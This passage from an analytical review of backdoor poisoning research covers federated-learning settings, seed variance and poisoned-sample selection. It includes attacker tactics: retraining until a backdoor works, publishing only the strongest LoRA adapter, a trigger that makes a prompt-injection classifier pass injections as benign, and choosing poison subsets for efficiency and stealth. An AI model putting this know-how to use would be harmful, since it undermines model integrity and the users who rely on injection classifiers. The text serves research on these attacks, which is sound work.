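| Local epochs, 2 to 20 | 13.0 | 62.2 | 35.5 | 27.3 |
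| Batch size, 128 to 32 | 3.9 | 23.7 | 67.3 | not given |
| Momentum, 0.8 to 0.99 | 6.3 | 18.4 | 10.3 | 26.8 |
| Weight decay, 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1.8 | 4.7 | 14.5 | 9.9 |

More epochs and smaller batches both give honest clients more training steps per round, so according to the equation they should help for the same reason a higher learning rate does. A3FL, the strongest attack, barely weakened while it was running.

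Lifespans fell much more. The higher learning rate shortened the longest lifespan the attacker could achieve by 87% to 100%, depending on the attack. More epochs shortened it by over 91% for every attack, and smaller batches by over 70%.

Weight decay mainly affected the backdoors after the attack ended. The stronger penalty lowered A3FL's success by less than two points during the attack but by up to 35 points afterwards, and it cut the backdoor's lifespan by 96%. Lifespans for the other three attacks fell by 62% to 100%. This agrees with the toy model of trigger learning, in which a penalty needs many steps to take effect. The attack lasted only 200 rounds, but training then continued for another 4,000, which gave the penalty time to weaken the backdoor.

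Lachnit and Karame also tested a plain dirty-label attack, which comes closest to the data poisoning in the previous sections. Raising the honest clients' local epochs from 2 to 20 lowered its success rate during the attack by up to 70.7 points, and reducing the batch size from 128 to 32 lowered it by up to 36.2 points. Neither adjustment changed clean accuracy by more than 0.72 points. The higher learning rate lowered the attack's best success rate by only 13.2 points.

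IBA, an attack that computes a separate trigger for each image, was a partial exception. Weight decay hardly affected it, and at every honest learning rate, at least one malicious learning rate kept its success above 50% for all 4,000 rounds. Such triggers partly work as adversarial perturbations, which need no backdoor, so part of their success does not depend on anything honest training could make the model forget. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of federated backdoor attacks, measured success rates of up to 60% for this type of trigger before any poisoning had begun.

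Some of the changes that reduced attack success also lowered clean accuracy substantially. An honest learning rate of 0.2 gave about the same clean accuracy as 0.05, but the figures in the table are for 0.5. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, raising the honest rate lowered clean accuracy by up to 20.8 points, more than the 19.5-point drop in FCBA's success. Higher momentum lowered clean accuracy by up to 24.8 points on CIFAR-10. For A3FL, Chameleon and DarkFed, more epochs lowered it by less than 3 points and smaller batches by less than 1 point.

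Low attack success can also mean that the whole model has failed. With some combinations of batch sizes, FCBA's success fell to almost zero, but only because clean accuracy had also fallen to 10%, the level of random guessing among ten classes. The same happened with DarkFed when its malicious learning rate was too high. An attacker would avoid these settings, and the low success rates don't show that the honest clients' training resisted the backdoor.

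### The regression

Lachnit and Karame then fitted linear regressions to the results, with the five honest settings as predictors. The learning rate and the number of local epochs had a statistically significant effect on success during the attack. For success after the attack and for lifespan, weight decay and batch size were also significant. Momentum was not significant for any of the three outcomes.

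The regressions have R² values of 0.19, 0.16 and 0.17, so they leave more than 80% of the variation unexplained. Much of that variation probably comes from differences between the attacks and between the malicious clients' settings, which the regressions don't include as predictors. The low values therefore don't mean that honest clients' settings are unimportant, but the regressions can't predict how long a particular backdoor will last.

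### Attackers who respond

Unlike Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, Lachnit and Karame tested attackers who adapt to the honest clients' settings. For each honest setting, the greedy attacker picks the malicious value that worked best against it in the earlier experiments. The stochastic attacker uses an evolutionary search program to tune all its settings together, which takes more computing power but can find combinations that the greedy attacker misses. Each comes in two versions, one that only maximizes attack success and one that also tries to keep the loss of clean accuracy within 5%.

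Against the greedy attacker, the researchers searched 24 combinations of honest settings, with and without defenses. They looked for high clean accuracy and low attack success during the attack, and recommend these settings for honest clients:

- learning rate 0.15, shrinking by 0.1% per round
- momentum 0.9
- weight decay 0.0005
- 10 local epochs
- batch size 32

The weight decay is the same as in most of the earlier papers, although stronger weight decay had shortened backdoor lifespans considerably. The search did not optimize for lifespan, so it was unlikely to select the stronger setting.

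The next table shows the results without any defense. The first figure in each cell is for the original honest and malicious settings. The second is for the recommended honest settings against a stochastic attacker who cares only about attack success. These runs used a shorter attack of 100 rounds and followed the model for 1,000 rounds after it ended.

| Attack | Success during attack | Clean accuracy during attack | 50% lifespan, rounds |
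|---|---|---|---|
| A3FL | 95.6% → 85.3% | 86.9% → 79.8% | 1,000 → 3 |
| Chameleon | 72.3% → 12.3% | 88.9% → 84.7% | 312 → 0 |
| DarkFed | 22.4% → 16.7% | 84.2% → 84.3% | 0 → 0 |
| FCBA | 52.6% → 3.4% | 63.3% → 11.6% | 237 → 0 |

The A3FL result is the best evidence that honest clients' settings matter. When the stochastic attacker also tried to preserve clean accuracy, the attack still succeeded about 75% of the time while it was running, but its lifespan fell from at least 1,000 rounds to 14. Average success after the attack ended fell from 74.5% to 23.0%, while clean accuracy barely changed, at 86.8% compared with 86.9%. Someone choosing settings only for final accuracy could have picked either group, but the published settings produced a far more durable backdoor.

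Chameleon's results are harder to interpret because its original settings gave a clean accuracy of 90.5% after the attack, the highest of the four attacks, while the recommended settings gave 86.9%. A victim who wanted accuracy would have preferred the original settings, which also let the backdoor last 312 rounds. Lachnit and Karame write in their abstract that well-chosen settings improve robustness "without sacrificing main task accuracy", but for Chameleon the recommended settings lowered accuracy by 3.6 points.

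FCBA's result mostly reflects a failed attack. Clean accuracy was only 11.6%, so the attacker had ruined the model instead of planting a backdoor in it. Lachnit and Karame report that success fell by an average of 31.3 points across the four attacks. Without FCBA, the average fall is 25.3 points, most of it from Chameleon.

The outcome was usually similar with defenses. For example, under FoolsGold, which reduces the influence of clients whose updates look suspiciously alike, the recommended settings lowered A3FL's success rate from 95.0% to 72.8% and its lifespan from 994 rounds to 8, with no loss of clean accuracy.

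In a few cases, the attack did better under the recommended settings than under the original ones. Against Krum, a defense that keeps only the update closest to the others, A3FL's success rate rose from 15.7% to 57.4%. Against Bulyan, a defense that discards outlying updates, Chameleon's rose from 9.5% to 27.3%. The malicious clients' tuning probably explains these increases, since the original attackers had not adapted their settings. Because both sides' settings changed at once, the differences throughout the comparison do not measure the effect of the honest clients' settings alone.

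### Dilution or regularization

The recommended settings greatly increase the amount of honest training in each round. With 50,000 images split among 100 clients, the average client has 500. At two epochs and a batch size of 64, the most common settings in the 15 papers, that client takes about 16 steps per round. At ten epochs and a batch size of 32, it takes about 156. If the learning rate also rises from 0.1 to 0.15 and the steps all point in roughly the same direction, honest clients can move the model about 15 times as far in a round. Dilution alone could account for a large part of the gains.

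Lachnit and Karame argue that the extra training adds little or no computation overall, because the model reached 80% accuracy in 164 rounds instead of 247. But for a client that took part in every round, local computation more than triples, from 494 passes over its data (247 rounds of two epochs) to 1,640 (164 rounds of ten epochs).

No experiment in the study separates dilution from regularization, but one result suggests that dilution is not the only cause. For FCBA, a higher honest learning rate lowered the attack's success rate on three network architectures even when the malicious rate rose in proportion, up to five times the honest rate. If dilution were the only cause, the effect would depend on the ratio of the two rates, so raising both in proportion would cause no lasting change.

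An experiment in the BackFed benchmark also varied the server's learning rate, a factor the server can apply to the averaged update before adding it to the model. This rate scales honest and malicious updates equally and doesn't change the clients' local training procedure. Dao and colleagues found that a higher server rate made a fixed-patch attack more successful while it was running and made the model forget the backdoor faster afterwards.

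Larger steps by all clients can thus explain the shorter backdoor lifespans in Lachnit and Karame's experiments, but not the lower success during the attack. That lower success may come from local training at a high learning rate, through either regularization or instability. The comparison is only suggestive because the two studies used different attacks. A direct test would train honest clients at a high rate, then shrink their updates to the usual size before averaging. If the backdoor stayed weak, dilution by large honest updates could not be the cause.

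### One set of random seeds

Lachnit and Karame fixed all their random seeds to make the runs reproducible, so almost all their figures are single-seed results. They report only one test with several seeds, which was of a modified FCBA attack. FCBA needs 14 malicious clients, one for each combination of trigger pieces, but their setup had ten, so they let each client pick a combination at random. They ran this version with five seeds to check that the change did not weaken the attack, and its success was slightly higher than the original's in four of the five runs. They did not repeat any of the comparisons between honest settings with several seeds.

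The largest differences, such as Chameleon's 62-point fall, are unlikely to be chance, but the smaller ones could be, including the 1.8 points for A3FL under stronger weight decay. Lifespans need particular caution because Lachnit and Karame count up to the last round with success above 50%, so a single late spike can add hundreds of rounds. Zhang and colleagues stop counting when success first drops below 50%, so late spikes have no effect, but one early dip can end the count. The two definitions can give very different lifespans for the same run.

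### Other assumptions that change the result

Federated learning papers differ in many settings besides the learning rate of honest clients. Dao and colleagues list several, including the number of attackers, the share of poisoned data, how unevenly the data is spread among clients, and whether the server gives larger datasets more weight. They also found errors in published code. For example, A3FL's code let the values of poisoned images range from −2 to 2 instead of 0 to 1. They write that correcting this weakened the attack significantly, but they give no figure. Even so, A3FL reached 96.9% success in their benchmark and stayed above 50% for 299 of the 300 rounds they observed after the attack.

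The ResNet-18 in that benchmark reached only 74.0% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 before the attack, far below the 92% that Zhang and colleagues obtained with the same architecture. A victim would have had good reason to change the training. Dao and colleagues refer readers to their code for the detailed settings.

Assumptions about which clients take part in each round can matter as much as the learning rate. An older attack, DBA, also splits its trigger among clients. Its inventors found it stronger than an attack with a single shared trigger, but they assumed that all the malicious clients take part at the same time. When Dao and colleagues let the server choose clients at random, DBA succeeded 37.8% of the time and the ordinary patch attack 58.2%. DBA became stronger and more durable again when they restored the original assumption.

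Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, calculated how demanding such assumptions can be. They found that if a server picks 10 of 100 clients at random, an attacker who wants a 99% chance of having at least four malicious clients among them would have to compromise 71. This figure treats each pick as independent. If the server cannot pick the same client twice in a round, the attacker needs 69, which is still unrealistic.

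Lachnit and Karame avoided this problem because their ten malicious clients took part only when the server picked them. The server picked one per round on average, and none in about a third of rounds. But an attacker who controls 10% of all clients is still powerful if the clients are millions of phones.

Chen and colleagues re-tested attacks on images, text and tables under conditions closer to real use. Idealized tests often overstated the risk. Under the more realistic conditions, results varied more between datasets and were less stable over time, and several attacks that had looked consistently strong either stopped working or visibly damaged the model. They therefore recommend reporting an attack's stability and how much it lowers clean accuracy, along with its success rate.

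Lachnit and Karame also surveyed 14 software platforms for federated learning. Eleven of the platforms offer no defense against poisoning, and most rely on plain federated averaging, so Lachnit and Karame's results without a defense are the most relevant in practice.

Real clients also differ in speed and in how much data they hold, and Chen and colleagues expect them to train for different numbers of epochs. Lachnit and Karame assume that all honest clients share the same settings. When they gave each client its own random settings, clean accuracy stayed below 25% in four of six tests. Those clients differed in learning rate, momentum, weight decay and batch size as well as epochs, so the tests do not show whether the recommended settings would still work if the only difference were that slower clients trained for fewer epochs.

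## The same attack trained with different random seeds

In most of the experiments so far, researchers trained one model for each value of a training setting. Retraining while changing only the seed shows how much of the difference between those models could be due to chance.

### Five runs of four attacks

Tajalli and colleagues compared ten attacks on four image datasets, training each main configuration once for 200 epochs. In an appendix, they retrained four of the attacks on CIFAR-10 with four more seeds, at a poisoning rate of 5%. The four were BadNets, which adds a patch to the image; Blend, which faintly mixes in a second picture; BppAttack, which reduces the number of color levels; and WaNet, which warps the image slightly.

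| Attack | Success in the main run | Success over five seeds |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | Varies by less than 0.5 points |
| Blend | 99.8% | Varies by less than 0.5 points |
| BppAttack | 99.8% | Varies by less than 0.5 points |
| WaNet | 98.5% | 63.6% to 99.8% |

Two of the five WaNet runs produced a weaker backdoor, and the main run was one of the other three. If the researchers had started with the seed that gave 63.6%, their main table would show WaNet as a mediocre attack, and readers could not have known that other seeds gave better results. Changing the target class instead of the seed changed the success rate of each of the four attacks by less than one point, so that test alone would not have revealed WaNet's weak runs.

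The seed can also change which results count as successful attacks. To check that failed backdoors do not distort their other measurements, Tajalli and colleagues repeated their analysis without the configurations whose success rates were below 60% or 80%. WaNet passes the 80% limit with a success rate of 98.5% but would fail it with 63.6%. Grond, a clean-label attack, passes the 60% limit on Imagenette with 60.2% and fails it on CIFAR-100 with 58.7%, each measured in a single run. The study's main conclusions were the same with and without these filters, so misclassifying a few configurations would probably not change them.

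### Adap-Patch at two poisoning rates

One pair of results in the same study looks like an error. On CIFAR-10, Adap-Patch succeeded 30.1% of the time with 2,500 poisoned images (5%), but 92.2% of the time with 150 (0.3%). On the other three datasets, success rates were higher with more poisoning. On CIFAR-100, for example, the attack succeeded 66.7% of the time at 5% poisoning and 3.0% at 0.3%.

Each of these figures comes from one run, so chance could explain them. Tajalli and colleagues later trained Adap-Patch 14 more times on CIFAR-10 at the lower rate, four times with the original target class and five times with each of two others. Counting the original run, 13 of the 15 reached at least 80% and the weakest reached 71.5%, so the original 92.2% was not a lucky result.

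The researchers ran these repeats to check a finding about how well the attack hides inside the network, and they repeated only the configuration that had worked. None of the 15 runs used 5% poisoning, so they cannot show whether 30.1% is typical at that rate. But 30.1% is 41 points below the weakest of the 15, so probably either Adap-Patch is usually weak at 5% or its success varies much more there than at 0.3%.

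Other single runs favor the first explanation. Adap-Patch reached 28.7% on VGG16 and 23.4% on ViT-Small, and the ResNet18 column of the same table repeats the 5% figures. If half of all runs at 5% worked well, three weak results in a row would happen only one time in eight. This assumes the runs were independent. If the three networks shared the same poisoned images, a poor choice of images could have weakened all three results.

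Adap-Blend, a closely related attack, also did worse on CIFAR-10 at the higher rate, scoring 53.9% compared with 87.9% at the lower one. Both attacks weaken the link between the trigger and the target class so that poisoned images look more like clean ones inside the network. More poisoned data may therefore not strengthen them as it usually would. Several new runs at 5% would show whether the low figure is typical.

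### A finer sweep with three seeds

A single seed can also give a wrong impression of how adding more poison affects a backdoor. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* describes an attacker who publishes a LoRA adapter that labels texts as benign or as prompt injections, which try to override a language model's instructions. When a text starts with a certain technical citation, the backdoored adapter labels it benign.

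The attacker adds poisoned examples to 546 clean ones. In a first sweep with one seed, the backdoor seemed to appear suddenly, with the attack's success rate rising from 1.7% with 10 poisoned examples to 100% with 25. The test set has 60 injections, so 1.7% means the attack succeeded on one text, the same as for an adapter trained without poison.

A second sweep used three seeds for every number of examples from 15 to 24, for a total of 30 adapters.

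| Poisoned examples | Mean success | Standard deviation, points |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 31.1% | 8.6 |
| 16 | 30.6% | 6.8 |
| 17 | 39.4% | 7.9 |
| 18 | 45.6% | 13.9 |
| 19 | 56.1% | 5.5 |
| 20 | 72.8% | 17.1 |
| 21 | 78.9% | 15.5 |
| 22 | 68.9% | 21.7 |
| 23 | 91.7% | 2.4 |
| 24 | 93.9% | 6.4 |

The mean rises gradually over this range, and the spread is widest between 18 and 22 examples. The drop at 22 does not show that the extra example hurt the attack, because the standard error of the difference between 21 and 22 examples is about 19 points, nearly twice the drop. A sudden rise is still possible between 10 and 15 examples, where the second sweep has no data.

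The table gives no results for individual adapters, but three runs, each tested on 60 texts, can produce only certain means and standard deviations. For 20 poisoned examples, the only combination that fits is successes on 32, 42 and 57 texts, or 53%, 70% and 95%. This reconstruction assumes that the standard deviation was calculated by dividing by the number of runs rather than by one less, because only that formula fits the rows for 19 and 23 examples. The reconstruction agrees with a separate test in the adapter study, which gives 53% for an adapter trained with 20 poisoned examples.

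A researcher who trained only one of these three adapters could conclude either that 20 examples are enough for a reliable backdoor or that the trigger works only about half the time, depending on the seed. Clean accuracy would not help tell the adapters apart, since its mean stayed between 94.5% and 96.8% throughout the sweep. The adapter study attributes the spread to which examples the attacker happened to poison, but the same seed also set the starting weights and the data order.

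### A mean that may describe no run

Reporting only a mean and a standard deviation can mislead readers even when a paper uses several seeds. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (Corallo, Conti and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary neural networks with neuro-symbolic models, which use a network to interpret an image and then fixed logical rules to compute the answer. In one task, the model receives a second number and a picture of a handwritten digit, and must add the two. The attacker can alter only the training data.

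In an appendix, the researchers tested several poisoning rates over five seeds. For the ordinary network, with a sum of 9 as the target, the attack success rate at 2% poisoning was 0.277 ± 0.352. Because the spread is larger than the mean, the attack probably worked well with some seeds and barely at all with others, rather than working on roughly a quarter of the triggered images each time.

At poisoning rates of 0.5% and 1%, the success rate was 0.101 with almost no spread. This is probably the value for a network with no backdoor. One in ten pairs of a digit and a number adds up to 9, and the reported success rate appears to include these correct answers, although the paper's formula excludes them. The other targets show the same pattern. A sum of 13 is correct for six pairs in 100, and the success rate at low poisoning rates was 0.058. A sum of 0 is correct for one pair in 100, and the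 success rate was 0.009.

Now suppose that four of the five runs at 2% had no backdoor and scored 0.101, while one run scored x. The mean gives

(4 × 0.101 + x) / 5 = 0.277

so x is 0.981. The standard deviation provides a separate check. When one value out of five is d higher than the other four, the standard deviation (again dividing by the number of runs) is 0.4d. A standard deviation of 0.352 gives d = 0.88, and therefore x = 0.981 again.

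If no run scored below the starting value of about 0.10, the reported mean and standard deviation imply that, apart from rounding, one of the five runs had a nearly perfect backdoor and the other four had none. Each run's excess is defined here as its score minus 0.101. The mean implies that the five excesses add up to 0.88, and the mean and standard deviation together imply that their squares add up to 0.774, which is 0.88². When numbers are not negative, the sum of their squares equals the square of their sum only if at most one of them is above zero.

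Corallo and colleagues list their five seeds (0, 1, 2, 3 and 42) but not the result for each, so this too is a reconstruction. If it is right, no network had a success rate near 0.277. The same reasoning applies to the other poisoning rates. The last column below is inferred from the reported figures, not taken from the paper.

| Poisoning rate | Reported success | Runs with a working backdoor that would fit |
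|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.101 ± 0.003 | 0 of 5 |
| 1% | 0.101 ± 0.003 | 0 of 5 |
| 2% | 0.277 ± 0.352 | 1 of 5 |
| 5% | 0.459 ± 0.440 | 2 of 5 |
| 10% | 0.999 ± 0.000 | 5 of 5 |

The main experiments used 10% poisoning, where all five runs on this task worked. On a second task, multiplication, some runs still seem to have failed at 10%. With a patch as the trigger and 13 as the target, the mean success rate on the ordinary network was 0.599 ± 0.489, which fits three working backdoors and two failures. For targets 1 and 81 it was 0.801 ± 0.395, which fits four working backdoors and one failure. The text states that all attacks with target 13 reached at least 0.84 on the ordinary network, but this is inconsistent with the reported 0.599.

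A check on another attack, FTrojan, which hides its trigger in the image's frequency components, has a similar problem. FTrojan failed on both arithmetic tasks, so Corallo and colleagues tested it on plain digit recognition to make sure their version worked. They write that it reached the expected success rate there, but the rate was 0.604 ± 0.403 over five runs. At least one run must have done much worse than the mean, so the test does not show that the attack works reliably even on the easy task.

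A wide spread can also arise when the network fails to train properly in some runs. This evidently happened when FTrojan attacked a clothing classifier with T-shirts as the target, where clean accuracy was 0.618 ± 0.361. In the arithmetic results above, clean accuracy stayed around 0.98, so a victim would have seen no difference between a run with a backdoor and a run without one.

### Why the spread is greatest near the threshold

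In both studies, runs gave similar results when there was very little poison or plenty of it, and different results in between. The simplest explanation is that each run needs a certain amount of poison to learn the backdoor, and that this amount depends on the run's random choices. Very little poison would then be too little for every run, plenty would be enough for every run, and an amount in between would be enough for only some.

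If the backdoor is all or nothing, simple formulas describe the spread. Let a be the success rate without a backdoor, b the rate with one, and q the share of runs that learn it. Then

mean = a + q(b − a)

standard deviation = (b − a) × √(q(1 − q))

The standard deviation is zero when q is 0 or 1 and largest when q is 0.5. With a = 0.101, b = 0.981 and q = 0.2, the formulas give the addition task's mean of 0.277 and standard deviation of 0.352.

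These formulas also show that the mean can rise gradually even if individual models do not learn gradually. If every run jumped from no backdoor to a perfect one, but at different amounts of poison, the mean would still rise smoothly. The LoRA adapters did not behave quite like this, since some had intermediate success rates of 53% and 70%.

Partial backdoors need a slightly different explanation. Suppose the trigger adds some evidence for the target class. A test image changes class when this evidence exceeds the correct class's lead over the target class, which is larger for some images than for others. In an invented example, the evidence needed follows a bell curve across the test images, with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1.

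If the trigger's strength is 0.9 in one run and 1.1 in another, the success rates are 16% and 84%. If the strengths are 1.4 and 1.6, both rates are above 99.9%, and if they are 0.4 and 0.6, both are practically zero. The seed changes the trigger's strength by 0.2 in all three cases, but the success rate changes noticeably only near the threshold.

Carlini and Terzis (2021) had already run into this variance in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*. They attacked models that learn to match images with captions, and trained 32 models for each of three poisoning rates, which took nearly 10,000 hours of graphics-card time. For further experiments, they replaced the success rate with a score for how similarly a model represents different patched images. This score varied much less, so they needed only eight models per setting. In the invented example, it would be closer to the trigger's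 strength than to the number of images that change class.

Their results show that model size can also put an attack near the threshold. Models with 1 million parameters never learned the backdoor. With 5 million, the score was sometimes 5.4 and sometimes 0.3, and with 30 million it was always between 5.1 and 5.9.

A stronger trigger can also move an attack away from the threshold. Corallo and colleagues doubled the strength of WaNet's warp in the addition task, using the coarsest of three warping grids. With a target of 0, mean success on the ordinary network rose from 0.729 to 0.945, and the standard deviation fell from 0.225 to 0.044. Results for the other two targets changed in the same direction.

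Training settings also affect how many poisoned samples an attack needs. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo on 1,000 training samples to answer in German after a trigger. At the lowest learning rate they tried, the attack needed 90 poisoned samples to exceed 80% success. At a rate 16 times as high, it needed only 20. With 50 poisoned samples, the attack would therefore miss that level at the lower rate but exceed it at the higher one. So even if results vary little between seeds under an author's training settings, they may vary more under a victim's.

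The resistance points in the Mithridates experiments lie about halfway up the poisoning curve, where runs should differ most, so some of the difference between two resistance points could come from the random seeds.

Results near the threshold can vary widely between seeds, but they don't always. The three LoRA adapters with 19 poisoned examples averaged 56.1% with a standard deviation of only 5.5 points, so each had a backdoor that worked about half the time. The smaller adapters in the adapter study also varied little, averaging 52.8% with 25 examples. Three runs can also agree by chance. WaNet varied widely at 5% poisoning on CIFAR-10, although its one run at 2% reached 95.3%. Networks have difficulty learning such faint triggers, so 5% may still not be comfortably above the threshold for every seed.

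### Three seeds in language-model pretraining

Researchers rarely repeat the training of a large language model from scratch because it is so expensive, but Souly and colleagues used three seeds for every configuration. They show the spread as a band between the lowest and highest runs and do not give standard deviations.

The attack worked with every seed at 250 and 500 poisoned documents and failed at 100. With 500 documents, the bands for the different models overlapped throughout training. For 250, the researchers claim only that models of different sizes learned the backdoor at similar stages. They also found that success followed the number of poisoned documents more consistently in larger models, similar to Carlini and Terzis's result.

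These experiments are good evidence that 250 documents are enough for this attack. They give little information about how much results vary between seeds near the threshold, which lies somewhere between 100 and 250 documents, because the researchers trained no models in that range. With 150 documents, for instance, one seed might produce a backdoor and another might not.

The smaller fine-tuning experiments did cover the threshold where the attack starts to work. Souly and colleagues taught GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German. With a 1,000-sample dataset, they trained two models for most numbers of poisoned samples and three for 30 to 60 poisoned samples, where the results varied more. In that dataset and two larger ones, success first exceeded 80% between 50 and 90 poisoned samples.

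The plots for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct show all five runs per setting, with the median highlighted. The individual points matter because a median can hide failed runs. If three of five runs succeed and two fail completely, the median run is still a successful attack.

### Which attackers can discard a weak run

An attacker who trains the model can test it before handing it over. If the backdoor is weak, the attacker can change the seed and train again. Suppose each run has a probability q of producing a working backdoor, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of m runs works is

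1 − (1 − q)^m

For q = 0.2, the share that fits the addition task at 2% poisoning, the chance that at least one run works is 67% with five runs and 89% with ten. An attacker who keeps training until one run works would need five runs on average, which takes little compute for a small model.

An attacker who publishes a LoRA adapter is in this position. The adapter study assumes that the attacker controls the data and the training, and can test an adapter before publishing it. With 20 poisoned examples, the attacker could publish only the one of the three adapters that succeeds 95% of the time, so the mean of 72.8% understates the threat. The attacker could also use 50 examples, since nobody else inspects the training data, although using fewer may leave less evidence of the backdoor in the finished adapter.

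An attacker who controls only the training data can't choose the victim's seed. With q = 0.2, an attack on a single victim has an 80% chance of failing, and the attacker may never find out whether it did. More poisoned data or a stronger trigger would make success more likely but also make the poison easier to notice.

The mean is more useful to a data-only attacker who has many potential victims. If 100 people train on the same poisoned dataset and each has a 20% chance of ending up with a backdoor, about 20 will, and the attacker does not need to know which. Each time a victim retrains on the same data, the attacker gets another chance. Training several models and keeping the most accurate gives a victim little protection, because it is almost impossible to tell from clean accuracy which models learned the trigger.

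How much the spread in WaNet's success rate matters can depend on whether the attacker is able to retrain the model. Tajalli and colleagues classify WaNet as an attack by someone who controls the training, and who therefore loses only the time needed to retrain after a run with 63.6% success. Corallo and colleagues used WaNet's warp in a data-only attack at 10% poisoning, where the attacker could not try again if the backdoor turned out weak in the victim's training run. On the addition task, the attack's mean success on the ordinary network was between 0.84 and 0.87, depending on the target, with standard deviations of 0.13 to 0.21.

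## The choice of which samples to poison

An attacker who poisons 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images can choose from an enormous number of subsets. Most researchers pick one at random, so the success rate they report depends on which images were picked as well as on the trigger and the training. Few of the seed experiments in the previous section separate the effect of this selection from that of the training, and in the LoRA adapter study one seed controlled both.

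Some researchers have looked for subsets of samples that work better for poisoning than random subsets of the same size. A large gain shows that the choice of subset matters, but not how much results usually differ between two random subsets.

### Keeping the images that a network forgets

In ordinary training, the images that a network learns, forgets and has to relearn often matter most for drawing the boundary between classes. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2022) applied this idea to poisoned images. It counted a forgetting event whenever the network assigned a poisoned image to the target class at one point in training and to another class at the next.

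In a VGG-16 network trained on CIFAR-10 with about 2,500 poisoned images, 66% of those images had no forgetting events, 17% had one and 17% had at least two. Removing up to 40% of the poisoned images, starting with those that had the fewest events, hardly weakened the attack, whereas removing them at random weakened it from the start.

An attacker might try to poison a very large number of images, train once and keep the most forgotten ones. This works poorly because a network with plenty of poison learns the trigger so easily that the differences between images mostly disappear. Xia and colleagues therefore search with a small pool, in a procedure they call the Filtering-and-Updating Strategy (FUS):

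1. Pick the intended number of images at random and poison them.
2. Train a network from scratch on the poisoned dataset and count the forgetting events for each poisoned image.
3. Discard the half of the pool with the fewest events.
4. Refill the pool with random images from the full training set.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the pool has gone through ten rounds.

The last round also ends with a refill, so about half of the final subset consists of fresh random picks.

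With the Blend trigger on CIFAR-10, FUS needed 47% to 75% as many poisoned images as random selection to reach the same success rate. On ten classes from ImageNet, it needed 68% to 74% as many. In one comparison, FUS reached a success rate of 97.7% with 1,000 images, while a version that discarded the whole pool in every round, which amounts to random selection, reached 97.0% with 1,750.

Each search trains ten networks, so Xia and colleagues compared the best of three searches with the best of 30 runs that used randomly selected samples. This equalizes the computing time, but the best run may have succeeded partly through luck in training, which an attacker who controls only the data cannot reproduce when the victim trains a model.

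In a separate test, the best of ten random subsets was only about one point above the average for each of four target classes. FUS gained 2 to 5 points on CIFAR-10, so a deliberate search can find subsets that a few random draws would probably miss.

The mix of classes FUS selects does not explain its gains. When the target was "truck", FUS picked more automobiles than any other class, but random subsets with the same mix did no better than ordinary random ones.

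### Why a simple ranking can do worse than chance

For BackdoorBench, Wu and colleagues compared random selection with three rules based on how confident a network trained on clean data was in each class for every training image. The least-confidence rule selects the images with the lowest confidence in the correct label. The maximum-entropy rule selects those with confidence spread most evenly over the classes, and the minimum-margin rule selects those with the smallest gap between the two leading classes. The comparison covered 16 cases, combining four triggers, two datasets (CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs of GTSRB) and two poisoning rates (1% and 10%).

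Two versions of the benchmark's paper describe the results differently. In the January 2024 version, Wu and colleagues write that random selection was the best strategy in most cases. Least confidence and maximum entropy beat random selection and minimum margin in only one of the 16 cases, BadNets with 10% poisoning on GTSRB. In the July 2024 version, they emphasize that selection matters, especially at low poisoning rates. At 1%, random selection and minimum margin generally did better than the other two strategies, while at 10% most strategies gave similar results.

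The two descriptions are compatible. None of the three rules reliably beat random selection, but at 1% a poor rule could do worse. Both versions show the success rates only in a chart, so the size of the differences is hard to judge. The experiment is also weak evidence about the best possible selection, because all three rules ignore the trigger.

Rankings that take the trigger into account can fail too. In *A Proxy Attack-Free Strategy for Practically Improving the Poisoning Efficiency*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2023) measured how similar each image's features remain after the attacker adds the trigger. The 500 most similar images produced a stronger attack than the 500 least similar ones, but both groups were less effective than 500 random images. Drawing 500 at random from the 5,000 most similar images worked better than ordinary random selection.

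Li, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Explore the Effect of Data Selection on Poison Efficiency in Backdoor Attacks*, found the same pattern with a ranking based on how much the trigger changes the gradient of the loss. Both groups blame a lack of diversity. Top-ranked images tend to resemble each other, so the network learns the trigger on a narrow range of images. This could also explain the poor results of two of the BackdoorBench rules.

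*Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* uses confidence differently, to hide the poison. Most randomly chosen samples lie near the center of their own class in the network's features. After poisoning, they form a cluster separate from the clean images of the target class, and many defenses look for such clusters.

The attacker trains a stand-in network on clean data and selects images that the network nearly confuses with the target class. If the network gives a truck 48% for "truck" and 45% for "airplane", the gap is three percentage points, and the truck is a good candidate for an attack that targets airplanes. The attacker sets the largest allowed gap so that the desired number of images qualifies. The minimum-margin rule ignores the target class, so it would also accept a truck that looks like an automobile, which doesn't help this attack. The subset that is hardest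 to detect may not be the one with the highest attack success rate.

### Twenty images or four examples

The choice of subset should matter most when the attacker can poison very few samples. *Diversity Matters* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven selection methods with 20 to 150 poisoned images. The paper's own method uses features from a public pre-trained network to group all images outside the target class into as many clusters as there are images to poison, then picks the image nearest the center of each cluster. The table gives success rates in percent, with standard deviations over five runs.

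| Dataset and trigger | Poisoned images | Random | FUS | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 20 | 81.2 ± 2.3 | 86.1 ± 3.9 | 98.3 ± 0.7 |
| CIFAR-10, Blend | 20 | 87.3 ± 4.4 | 88.4 ± 3.4 | 96.4 ± 1.0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, BadNets | 150 | 83.8 ± 2.3 | 86.0 ± 2.4 | 93.8 ± 0.6 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, Blend | 100 | 93.3 ± 0.4 | 93.8 ± 1.8 | 98.2 ± 1.1 |
| Imagenette, BadNets | 23 | 68.3 ± 14.7 | 78.7 ± 5.7 | 96.1 ± 1.7 |
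| Imagenette, Blend | 94 | 86.3 ± 3.9 | 92.6 ± 3.2 | 95.0 ± 2.0 |

Choosing diverse samples is not enough on its own. Yang and colleagues also tried a rule that selects images so that every image, however unusual, is close to a selected one. This tends to use the few available picks on outliers. On CIFAR-10 with BadNets, the average success rate under this rule was about 51%, some 30 percentage points lower than with random selection.

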